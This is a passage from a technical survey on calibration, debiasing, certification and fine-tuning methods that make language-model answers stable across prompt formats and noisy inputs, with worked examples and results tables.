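Researchers call the output corrections "calibration", which here means removing a known bias, as when someone zeroes a scale. The previous section used the word differently, to mean matching stated confidence to accuracy.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had GPT-3 classify texts by comparing the probabilities of answer words such as "Positive" and "Negative". With the smallest version of the model, just reordering four solved examples in the prompt could raise accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to answers that were frequent in the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in its training data. These biases usually shifted the probabilities in a simple way. With one prompt, the normal 50% cutoff produced many false positives, but a 68% cutoff would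 have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

Finding that cutoff directly requires labelled reviews. Contextual calibration estimates the shift without them, by putting a content-free input such as "N/A" where the review would go. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, although an unbiased model would give 50%. The method then divides each answer's probability by its probability on the content-free input:

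corrected score(y) = p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A")

Suppose GPT-3 rates a review as 58% positive and 42% negative. The corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. With two possible answers, this is the same as raising the cutoff for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities over "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word. They report that average accuracy rose by up to 30 points for GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2.

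But "N/A" is not always neutral. In some tasks, the model must judge whether one text answers another. If both texts are "N/A", they match, which may bias the model toward "yes". *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found this problem with PaLM 2, a family of Google models. On QNLI, a task of this kind, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of the small version, PaLM 2-S, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

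### Estimating the bias from a batch

Batch calibration uses real questions instead of a blank one. It takes B unlabelled questions in the same template, averages the log probability of each answer over them, and subtracts the average:

corrected score(y) = log p(y | x) − (1/B) · Σ log p(y | xᵢ)

In the earlier example with two templates, template A produced a score (yes minus no) of +1.5 for the question whose correct answer was yes and +0.5 for the question whose correct answer was no. Subtracting their average, +1, leaves +0.5 and −0.5, which makes both answers correct. The same calculation corrects template B's error.

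Zhou, Wan and colleagues compared the methods on 13 classification tasks, with one solved example per class in the prompt:

| Method | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

About ten unlabelled questions were enough for a good estimate of the average. The software can start with a few questions and update the estimate as more arrive. With labelled data, a developer can try multiplying the subtracted average by different strengths between, say, −5 and 5, and keep the one that works best. This raised PaLM 2-S's average score by only one more point.

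The average log probability reflects how common each answer is as well as the model's bias. If most of the correct answers are no, the average should favour no, and subtracting it removes useful information. Suppose an unbiased model classifies online messages as threats if they score above 0 and as harmless otherwise. Threats score +2 on average and harmless messages −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If half of the messages are threats, the average is 0 and batch calibration changes nothing. If only a tenth are threats, the average is −1.6, and subtracting it raises the average score of harmless messages to −0.4. About 34% of them are then classified as threats, and overall accuracy falls from 98% to 69%.

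### Reordering answer options

In a multiple-choice test, a model may favour a label such as A whatever the option beside it says. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) proposes a correction called PriDe, which treats the probability of a label as a product:

p(label) ∝ preference for the label × support for the option beside it

To separate the two factors, the software asks a few questions several times and rotates the options, so that each option appears once beside each label. It then averages the log probability of each label over the rotations:

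preference(label) ∝ exp(average of log p(label))

Every label has had every option beside it, so the options contribute equally to all the averages, and any remaining difference comes from the labels. In this invented example, the model slightly prefers the right answer but also likes the label A:

| Order of options | p(A) | p(B) | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: Sydney, B: Canberra | 55.1% | 44.9% | Sydney |
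| A: Canberra, B: Sydney | 64.7% | 35.3% | Canberra |

Averaging the logs and exponentiating gives √(0.551 × 0.647) = 0.597 for A and √(0.449 × 0.353) = 0.398 for B. Scaled to add up to 1, the preferences are 60% for A and 40% for B. Dividing the first row by these preferences gives 0.551/0.6 = 0.92 for Sydney and 0.449/0.4 = 1.12 for Canberra, so the answer is now Canberra, which is correct.

The software averages the model's label preferences over the few reordered questions and uses the average to correct the answers to the others, which it asks only once. If a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, reordering 50 of them takes 150 extra calls, while reordering all of them would take 3,000. This shortcut assumes that the model's preference for a label is about the same on every question.

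PriDe mostly changes answers that the model was unsure about. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model assigned its chosen answer an average probability of 0.81 across all questions, but 0.50 on the questions where PriDe changed the answer. Rotating the options of every question changed answers with a higher average probability, 0.66. Some preferences may therefore be stronger on particular questions than a single correction allows for.

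### A comparison on 52 tasks

The inventors of most of these methods ran their own tests of them. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several of the methods under the same conditions. They used 52 tasks from Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks. Of these, 19 were multiple-choice and 33 were classification tasks with two to four categories. They tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and varied formatting such as separators, letter case and option labels.

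The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples. Besides batch calibration, the main alternatives were:

- Template ensembles average the answer probabilities from five formats.
- Sensitivity-aware decoding replaces 15% of the input tokens at random several times, and marks down answers whose probability varies a lot. An answer's score is 0.7 times its probability minus 0.3 times this variation.
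- LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, uses labelled examples in varied formats.

Seleznyov and colleagues ranked the methods by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance, and remains informative when one class is much more common than the others. They did this once with the original tasks and once after removing examples until 90% of those left belonged to one class. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best:

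| Method | Original tasks | 90% in one class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA with varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Baseline | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensembles | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

When one class dominated, batch calibration did worse than no correction, as expected from the example of the harmless messages. A developer who knows roughly how common each class is could adjust for this, but the plain method can't distinguish a biased model from a set of questions in which some classes are more common.

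These ranks measure how well the models classified. To measure stability, Seleznyov and colleagues used the spread between the best and worst of ten formats. On the original tasks, batch calibration significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all eight. Template ensembles reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could drag down the average. Fine-tuning with LoRA gave far higher accuracy because it used labelled examples of the same tasks, but it reduced the spread for only one model.

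The way software reads the answer also mattered. Across the 52 tasks, the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy between formats averaged 16 points when the software looked for an exact match in the model's reply, and 1.5 points when it picked the most probable valid answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 5.5 and 3 points. When a task has a fixed list of answers, comparing their probabilities is an easy way to make accuracy more stable before any correction.

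Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, so Seleznyov and colleagues also tried a majority vote over formats, using GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks:

| Model | Spread with one format at a time | Spread with a vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 points | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 points | |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

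The larger models were much more stable to begin with, though the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. The vote raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points for both, so nearly all of its benefit here was in consistency.

### Correcting the shift inside the model

Output corrections of this kind give every question in a template the same adjustment. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, whose theory of perturbation-induced bias predicts that the shift can differ from one input to the next, propose a more flexible method called debiasing for robustness. It has five steps:

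1. Collect clean questions for the task and make many perturbed versions of each.
2. Run the model on all of them, and record its last internal vector and its score for each possible answer.
3. For each perturbed version, subtract the clean score from the perturbed score to get the shift.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the shift, either one constant for all inputs or a linear function of the internal vector.
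5. Subtract the predicted shift from the model's scores on every new input.

The linear version uses ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty keeps the fit stable when the vectors have thousands of coordinates. The regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖ΨW − F‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of Ψ is the internal vector of one perturbed input, with a 1 added at the end for the constant term. The same row of F holds the shifts measured for that input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution takes a single calculation, with no gradual training:

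W = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ΨᵀF

The model's last layer is also a linear function of the internal vector, so a developer can merge the correction into that layer's weights. The corrected model then runs as fast as the original.

A correction fitted to perturbed inputs can harm clean ones, because the model applies it to both. Suppose that a positive score means yes, and that a perturbation lowers every score by 2.5. The correction adds 2.5 to everything:

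| Input | Correct answer | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Yes | +1 | +3.5 |
| Clean | No | −1 | +1.5 (wrong) |
| Perturbed | Yes | −1.5 (wrong) | +1 |
| Perturbed | No | −3.5 | −1 |

A linear function can avoid the new error if the internal vector shows whether the input is perturbed. Adding the same constant to every score can't get all four inputs right here, because the perturbed "yes" question needs more than 1.5 added and the clean "no" question stays correct only if less than 1 is added.

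### Gains on noisy inputs, losses on clean ones

Zhou and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B on tasks from Natural Instructions. For each task they took 200 examples and made 200 perturbed versions of each, half of them for fitting the correction. Some perturbations changed the format, and others added typos, invisible characters and stray markup to the text. They kept a task for a given model only if the perturbations lowered accuracy by more than 1% and balanced accuracy on clean examples was at least 70%. That left nine distinct tasks, with 19 combinations of task and model for format changes and 16 for text changes.

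The constant worked poorly. For tasks with two possible answers, the search for a constant that improved both accuracy on perturbed inputs and the bounds on the shift succeeded in only seven of 23 cases. Choosing the constant also required labelled examples, whereas the regression needs none and usually did better. On a task where the model has to choose the text that fits between the beginning and end of a story, format changes lowered Llama's accuracy by 19.3 points. The constant recovered 12.8 points but lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 8.3, while the regression recovered 14.4 and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8.

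The average results for the regression, as percentages of balanced accuracy, were:

| Changes | Model | Loss from perturbation | Share of the loss recovered | Change on clean inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Llama | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format | Qwen | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
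| Text | Qwen | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

Llama's 20.1% is misleadingly low. On one of its six tasks, classifying stereotypes, format changes lowered the score by only 2.3 points and the correction lowered it by another 3.9, which counts as a recovery of −169.6%. Measured by total points across all six tasks, the correction recovered about 61% of the loss. Qwen's 55.2% for text changes also means little, because it comes from three tasks on which the model's score had barely dropped.

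Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how many inputs are noisy. If it gains g points on perturbed inputs and loses c points on clean ones, it raises overall accuracy when more than c/(g + c) of inputs are perturbed. For Qwen under format changes, the average gain over the five tasks was 16.1 points and the average loss was 2.7, so the correction helps if more than about 14% of inputs are perturbed. For Llama under text changes, the gain was 11.1 points and the loss 13.4, so at least 55% would have to be perturbed, and few services receive that much damaged text. Zhou and colleagues' combined score for clean and perturbed inputs is positive in almost every case, but it gives clean inputs very little weight. On one task it shows an improvement of 2.4% for Llama, although accuracy rose by 2.3 points on perturbed inputs and fell by 36.3 on clean ones.

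The choice of tasks also favours the method. The paper lists results for Llama on 24 tasks under format changes, including those that failed the filter. Across all 24, the correction raised accuracy on perturbed inputs by an average of 2.4 points and lowered it on clean inputs by 2.7. On perturbed inputs, the six selected tasks gained an average of 13.9 points, while the other 18 lost an average of 1.4. The filter is reasonable if it reflects how people would use the method, since harmless noise needs no correction. But a developer would then have to measure the damage on each task first, rather than apply the correction everywhere.

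### A penalty to protect clean inputs

To control the damage to clean inputs, Zhou and colleagues add a third term to the regression:

‖ΨW − F‖² + λ‖W‖² + α‖Ψ_cW‖²

Ψ_c contains the internal vectors of the clean examples, so Ψ_cW is the correction those examples would receive. A positive α penalises this correction, and a larger α pushes it closer to 0.

Suppose that a clean input has the vector (1, 0), its perturbed version has (1, 1), and the perturbation shifts the score by −2. The second coordinate then indicates whether noise is present. With a very small λ and no extra penalty, the regression gives both coordinates a weight of −1. It predicts the right shift of −2 for the perturbed input, but also a false shift of −1 for the clean one. With a positive α much larger than λ, the weights become roughly 0 and −2, so the perturbed input still gets its full correction and the clean one gets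 almost none. If both vectors were (1, 0), the regression would predict the same shift for both inputs, and avoiding a false correction to the clean one would mean giving up the correction to the perturbed one.

In tests with Qwen, the penalty could eliminate the drop in performance on clean inputs for some tasks. On the story task described above, an α of 0.05 reduced this drop from 3.8 points to 0 and left the gain on perturbed inputs at 29.3 points. On another task, a negative α, which rewards larger corrections on clean inputs, worked better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may help when other features are harming performance.

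However, α is hard to choose reliably. On a task of choosing the right ending for a story, clean accuracy rose by 10 points with α = −0.05 and fell by 33.3 points with α = −0.01. These tests used only 30 clean examples per task, so a few answers could account for much of the difference. A developer would need many more clean examples to choose α with confidence.

### Longer answers

Scores for a short list of answers are easy to correct, but writing a summary or a worked solution requires the model to make a new choice at every token. For these tasks, Zhou and colleagues correct an internal vector in an earlier layer rather than the scores. They compare the vectors for clean and perturbed prompts at the last token before the answer, find the direction along which the differences vary most, and correct the vector only along that direction.

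They tried this on Qwen with text changes in four tests: Natural Questions and TriviaQA (factual questions), GSM8K (arithmetic) and XSum (summaries of news articles). The table shows the share of the lost performance that the correction recovered:

| Layer corrected | Natural Questions | GSM8K | TriviaQA | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 104.5% | 63.3% | 87.5% | 123.1% |
| 8 | 105.5% | 68.8% | 83.4% | 111.8% |
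| 16 | 79.6% | 59.4% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| 32 | −31.4% | −79.5% | −33.7% | −125.9% |

A figure above 100% means the model did better on perturbed prompts with the correction than on clean prompts without it. In all four tests, correction in the early layers improved the results and correction in layer 32 made them worse. One possible reason is that by layer 32, the effect of the noise has mixed with the model's choice of the next word, so a correction along one direction disturbs both. Zhou and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It comes from one model and 275 examples per test, and they don't report how the correction affected clean prompts.

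### What do the certificates promise?

A user may want to know how reliable a particular answer is under noise, as well as how reliable the model is on average, so Zhou and colleagues also calculate a robustness certificate for individual questions. For a certified question, the model correctly answers at least 90% of randomly perturbed versions, provided the assumptions hold.

The simplest version uses Chebyshev's inequality. If a quantity has standard deviation σ, the probability that it lies at least t from its mean is at most σ²/t². A model answers correctly when its margin is positive. If the margin under perturbation has a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, an error requires it to fall at least μ below its mean, so the probability of an error is at most σ²/μ².

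Suppose that a question has a clean margin of 4, and that perturbation lowers the margin by 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8:

| | Mean margin under perturbation | Limit on the error rate | Certified at 90%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before correction | 1.5 | 0.64/2.25 = 28% | No |
| After removing the shift | 4 | 0.64/16 = 4% | Yes |

The limit is conservative because it has to hold for any distribution with that mean and variance. If the margin were normally distributed, the error rate before correction would be only about 3%, but the question would still fail the test.

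With Chebyshev's inequality, the average share of certified questions changed as follows:

| Model | Format changes, before | Format changes, after | Text changes, before | Text changes, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Zhou and colleagues tested the certified questions on further perturbations, and the corrected models' balanced accuracy was between 91.9% and 100%, so the certificates held. But many questions without a certificate are also safe. On one task, only 2.9% of questions were certified for Qwen under format changes after correction, yet its accuracy on the rest was 97.8%. A correction can also raise accuracy while reducing the number of certificates. On the task of choosing a story's ending, it raised Llama's accuracy under format changes by 25.1 points,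 while the certified share fell from 18.6% to 2.9%.

A certificate for one question needs its clean version, and usually its correct answer as well. For new questions, a second formula gives a lower limit on the accuracy of the model under perturbation:

(1 − φ) · [s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m))]

Here, s is the number of the m sample questions that have certificates, φ is the error rate allowed for each of them, and ψ is the chance that the sample is misleading. For Qwen on a task of choosing titles for stories, 66 of 70 questions had certificates. With φ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.05, the lower limit on accuracy is 0.9 × (0.943 − 0.162), or about 70%. The measured accuracy on separate questions was 100%.

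These guarantees cover only the kinds of noise in the sample. Zhou and colleagues estimate the range of shifts from half of the perturbed versions, so a kind of typo missing from that half could cause a larger shift. The certificates also allow a tenth of the perturbations to fail, so an attacker who can search for those failures can still succeed.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does cover attacks. It runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the input can't alter the result, because the noisy copies of the changed input would be much like those of the original.

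For numerical inputs with normally distributed noise and two possible answers, the guaranteed distance is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the winning answer's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No change shorter than 0.64 can alter the answer, even if an attacker chooses it. Text has no such natural distance, so versions for language models use other kinds of noise, such as hiding random words.

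The guarantee is only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues object that the method depends on the original model's performance on noisy inputs, so, like any vote, it keeps an error that the model makes on most of the copies. Debiasing tries to correct such errors.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. With 100 noisy copies, each question takes 100 runs of the model, and estimating p closely enough for a useful guarantee requires many runs. Self-denoising can make a smoothed model more accurate by repairing the noisy copies first, but the repairs add further computation.

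### What does each method require?

The methods differ in the access and data that they need:

| Method | Access | Data | Extra runs of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual calibration | Answer probabilities | None | About three per template |
| Batch calibration | Answer probabilities | About ten unlabelled questions | None |
| PriDe | Label probabilities | A few unlabelled questions | Reorderings of those questions |
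| Debiasing | Model weights | Clean questions and perturbed versions | Thousands, once per task |
| Randomised smoothing | Answers only | None | Many for every question |

In the format tests, debiasing used 100 training questions in 100 formats each, or about 10,000 runs. A vote over five versions takes four extra runs per question, so debiasing requires fewer total runs after roughly 2,500 questions. Debiasing needs access to the model's weights, so customers of most commercial models can't use it, though the companies that own the models could.

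Debiasing needs clean examples, which are easier to get when the noise comes from the template, because the developer can choose a template that works and treat it as the clean one. But the developer can often just use that template for every question, without any correction. Debiasing is more useful when other people control the format or when users' typos cause the errors. However, for two of the three models, debiasing for text changes hurt performance on clean inputs much more than debiasing for template changes did.

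Batch calibration needs far less preparation, and Zhou and colleagues describe their own method as close to it in spirit. They don't report results for batch calibration on the same tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement a developer could get by subtracting an average from the output.

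## Does training on varied wordings make models more stable?

Another approach is to train the model to give the same correct answer to every version of a question. Training takes a lot of compute up front, but the model then needs only one call per question, while voting needs several. The developer needs access to the model's weights and a large set of training questions with known answers.

### Three ways to train for stability

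Fine-tuning usually minimises the cross-entropy loss:

CE = −ln p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer y, given the input x. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 0.69 if it is 50%. Software repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each weight affects their average loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

The simplest way to train for stability is to keep this loss and add more phrasings of each question to the data. Wei and colleagues did this in PAFT (2025). According to Sadrieh, a commercial language model writes the paraphrases, and training uses one phrasing for a fixed number of steps before switching to the next.

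Cross-entropy doesn't directly reward consistency, however. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and two wordings:

| Model | Probability of correct answer, wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average CE | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstable | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Stable | 67% | 67% | 0.40 | 0 |

Both models have the same average loss. PPCL (Qiang and colleagues, 2024) separates them by adding a penalty for the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

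L = λ₁ · CE(clean) + λ₂ · CE(perturbed) + λ₃ · JS(p, q)

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The distributions p and q are the model's token probabilities for the two wordings, averaged over the answer's tokens. With all three λ values at 1 and the cross-entropy terms averaged, the unstable model's loss rises to 0.50 and the stable model's stays at 0.40. The divergence is also 0 if a model is equally wrong on both wordings, so PPCL still needs the cross-entropy terms.

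CoIN (Yan and colleagues, 2024) works on the internal vectors instead. It adds a contrastive loss, which draws the vectors for two versions of a question together and pushes those for different questions apart:

L = CE + λ · L_c

L_c = −ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between two versions of the same question, and each s⁻ is the similarity to a question with a different answer. One of these questions uses the same template as the original, so the model can't succeed by matching templates. The constant τ is small, usually 0.05, which magnifies differences in similarity.

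For example, suppose that s⁺ is 0.80, the question in the same template has a similarity of 0.85, and another question has a similarity of 0.60. The loss L_c is 1.32. If training raises s⁺ to 0.90 and lowers the same-template question's similarity to 0.70, the loss falls to 0.02.

### Do the extra penalties help?

Sadrieh's thesis and his later paper with Štefánik, who co-supervised the thesis, each compare these approaches under the same conditions. Both use the same code base and almost the same data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

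Sadrieh and Štefánik trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others, whose types of task did not occur in training. They trained all the weights of the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, and used LoRA for the two models with 8 billion parameters. Their score, Rouge-L, measures how many words of the reply match the reference answer in the same order, and 100 is a perfect match. Averaging their results over the four models gives:

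| Training | Average | Best template | Worst template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One template per dataset | 56.7 | 68.3 | 36.3 |
| All templates, shuffled | 59.9 | 68.7 | 41.5 |
| All versions of a question in the same batch | 59.6 | 68.0 | 44.1 |
| One template per batch, as in PAFT | 59.9 | 69.1 | 44.2 |
| Templates with matching answers only, shuffled | 59.4 | 69.0 | 41.9 |
| PPCL | 59.0 | 68.4 | 40.9 |
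| CoIN | 58.9 | 67.9 | 42.6 |

More templates raised the average by about three points and the worst template's score by five to eight. Extra training steps don't explain these gains. When Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the small models on one template for five times as long, the average rose by only 0.5 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama. Training with one template per batch raised it by about five.

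PPCL and CoIN require templates with exactly the same answer text, so both had slightly fewer templates to learn from. Shuffling this smaller set without a penalty gave a slightly higher average than either method. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3 8B, so it can help, but a developer couldn't have predicted which model would benefit. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned PPCL's penalty weight only on the small models and didn't tune CoIN's, so better settings might narrow the gaps.

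Training on varied data didn't always improve the score on the worst template. On Llama 3.1 8B, that score fell from 51.9 to between 45.8 and 49.3 with the methods that changed only the data. Across the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of the average score. Similarly, Seleznyov and colleagues found that LoRA raised accuracy far more reliably than it reduced the spread across formats.

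The thesis recommends shuffling all the training data, while the paper favors one template per batch. The evidence is too noisy to show which is better. The one-template baseline for Qwen3 8B scored 58.5 in the thesis and 63.4 in the paper, a larger gap than that between any two of the trained Qwen3 8B models in the paper.

Putting solved examples in the prompt is an alternative to training. With four examples, the untrained Qwen3 8B averaged 66.0, close to the best trained version's 67.3. The other three models did much worse with solved examples than with training. The examples also came from the test datasets and included correct answers, which the trained models never had.

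### Stability on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

PPCL achieves what it trains for, but mostly on tasks it has already practised. For Llama 3.2 1B, the divergence between templates was:

| Training | New questions from trained tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One template | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

Shuffling alone removed most of the divergence on the trained tasks. PPCL removed a little more, but it was the least consistent of the three on new tasks.

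CoIN has a different problem. Its loss applies at the last token of the correct answer, where it does make the vectors for two versions of a question similar. But in use, the model has to start from the end of the prompt, before there is any answer. At that point, CoIN separated questions hardly better than the other methods on the Qwen models, and worse than the best of them on the Llama models. One likely reason is that training can reduce the loss by making the vectors encode the answer the model has just read, without representing the question any better.

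When Sadrieh moved the comparison to the end of the prompt, the measure of separation rose from 0.21 to 0.61 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 for Qwen3 0.6B. But the average score fell by 0.4 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen, and answers varied as much as before. Having similar vectors for equivalent questions is therefore not enough to make answers correct or stable.

Overfitting to the trained phrasings is easiest to see on familiar tasks. Sadrieh tested Llama 3.2 1B on new questions from the training tasks, using all the templates. The model scored 58.1 after training on one template and 70.5 after training on all of them. Training on all the templates, rather than one, also reduced variation between templates on the same question by 58%, but by only 23% on new tasks. The new tasks also used new templates, so the smaller reduction could be due to the unfamiliar tasks, the unfamiliar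 wording, or both.

### Conflicting gradients

A gradient has one number for each weight. Together, these numbers give the direction in which the loss increases fastest and how steeply it increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. When a batch contains several templates, ordinary training averages their gradients.

Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each template on the same questions. On 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates had gradients with opposite signs. The average gradient was about 20% shorter than the individual gradients because opposing values partly cancelled out. In the larger Llama model, Sadrieh and Štefánik found opposite signs on 64% of the LoRA weights. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which depend most on the exact wording.

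These figures are less serious than they seem, and they don't prove that averaging the gradients harms the model. There were about five templates per dataset, and if the signs of their gradients were random, at least two would disagree on 94% of the weights. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. Averaging five equally long gradients with that similarity gives a gradient about 20% shorter, so the lost length is another measure of the same disagreement. Some loss is normal whenever gradients differ.

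Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that using one template per batch gives better results because it keeps conflicting gradients out of the same batch. But a later batch in another template can still partly undo an earlier batch's changes, so the method may only spread the conflict over time.

### Merging gradients by sign

Sadrieh's two methods replace the average with a rule that removes opposing numbers. They adapt TIES and DARE, two techniques for merging separately trained models. Prompt-TIES has three steps:

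1. In each template's gradient, set the smallest 20% of the numbers to 0.
2. For each weight, add up what remains and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the numbers that have this sign, and ignore the zeros.

Take three templates and a model with five weights:

| Weight | Template A | Template B | Template C | Plain average | Prompt-TIES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +6 | +3 | +3 | +4 | +4 |
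| 2 | +5 | −4 | +2 | +1 | +3.5 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | +1 (removed) | +5 | −4 | +0.67 | +5 |
| 5 | +2 | −1 (removed) | +1 (removed) | +0.67 | +2 |

For weight 2, the total is positive (+3), so Prompt-TIES drops template B's −4 and averages +5 and +2. Weight 4 shows the risk of this rule. Templates B and C have nearly equal changes in opposite directions, but B's is slightly larger, so it alone determines the merged change.

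Prompt-DARE removes 20% of the numbers at random instead of the smallest, and divides the rest by 0.8 to make up for the loss. If it removes template A's +5 for weight 2, the remaining numbers become −5 and +2.5. Their total is negative, so the result is −5, which has the opposite sign from the Prompt-TIES result. Another random draw would usually give a positive result.

Sadrieh judged stability by the variance of a question's score across templates. He left out questions on which no template scored at least 37.5 out of 100, because a model that always fails would otherwise look perfectly stable. The results on new tasks for the two small models were:

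| Training | Llama: average score | Llama: variance | Qwen: average score | Qwen: variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All templates, shuffled | 52.2 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 0.124 |
| All versions in the same batch | 50.4 | 0.119 | 54.7 | 0.111 |
| PPCL | 52.1 | 0.124 | 51.1 | 0.143 |
| CoIN | 51.0 | 0.119 | 54.5 | 0.130 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 0.056 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 | 0.063 | 54.0 | 0.056 |

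Merging cut the variance by 44% to 50% compared with plain averaging of the same batches. Average scores fell by less than a point, except for Llama with Prompt-DARE.

Much of this improvement depends on how Sadrieh measured it. Rouge-L gives partial credit, so a model can get a steady, mediocre score by being partly wrong in every version. His appendix repeats the calculation for Llama using only questions that it answered perfectly with at least one template. The variance is then 0.127 with plain averaging and 0.095 with Prompt-TIES, so the reduction shrinks from 44% to 25%. When software instead chose the most probable answer option, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by 11% for Llama and by less than 2% for Qwen.

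The advantage also disappeared for the two 8B models. On Llama 3.1 8B, PPCL had the lowest variance, and on Qwen3 8B merging made almost no difference. Sadrieh suggests this is because LoRA updates from different templates don't share a common coordinate system. That explanation is doubtful, because the problem is known from merging separately trained adapters, and here all the gradients refer to the same adapter at the same moment. Model size is another possible explanation, since every model that benefited had at most about a billion parameters and both models that used LoRA had eight billion.

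### Why accuracy and stability come apart

Shuffling all the templates gave high accuracy but only average stability. This isn't surprising if one looks at the share of versions that a model answers correctly. For answers marked right or wrong, a share p gives a variance of p(1 − p):

| Change in the share answered correctly | Accuracy | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 0% to 50% | Rises | 0 to 0.25 |
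| From 50% to 100% | Rises | 0.25 to 0 |
| From 50% to 0% | Falls | 0.25 to 0 |

When a model learns to answer a difficult question in half of its wordings, it improves but becomes less stable. It can become stable again by learning the other half or by forgetting what it learned. In Sadrieh's tests, Llama 3.2 1B had a lower variance after training on only the third template of each dataset (0.103) than after training on all the templates (0.114), but its average score was five points lower.

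### Training on pairs of clean and noisy prompts

Sadrieh's templates contain no typos. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, trained models on noisy prompts with a method called CoIPO. For each training question, they took a clean prompt and added misspellings, replacement words or irrelevant text. The loss compares the model's token probabilities along the correct answer for three prompts:

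L = KL(noisy ‖ clean) − KL(noisy ‖ other)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. "Other" is a clean prompt for a different task. The loss falls when the noisy prompt produces nearly the same probabilities as its clean version and very different ones from the unrelated prompt. As printed, the loss has no term that directly rewards a correct answer.

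Yang and colleagues trained on 25 datasets and tested on five benchmarks of language understanding, with four kinds of noise. Their published averages include the clean prompts, so this table separates the two:

| Training | Llama 7B, clean | Llama 7B, noisy | Qwen2.5 7B, clean | Qwen2.5 7B, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.1% | 44.5% | 75.3% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts | 57.3% | 54.1% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
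| CoIN | 61.9% | 57.8% | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| CoIPO | 67.0% | 63.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |

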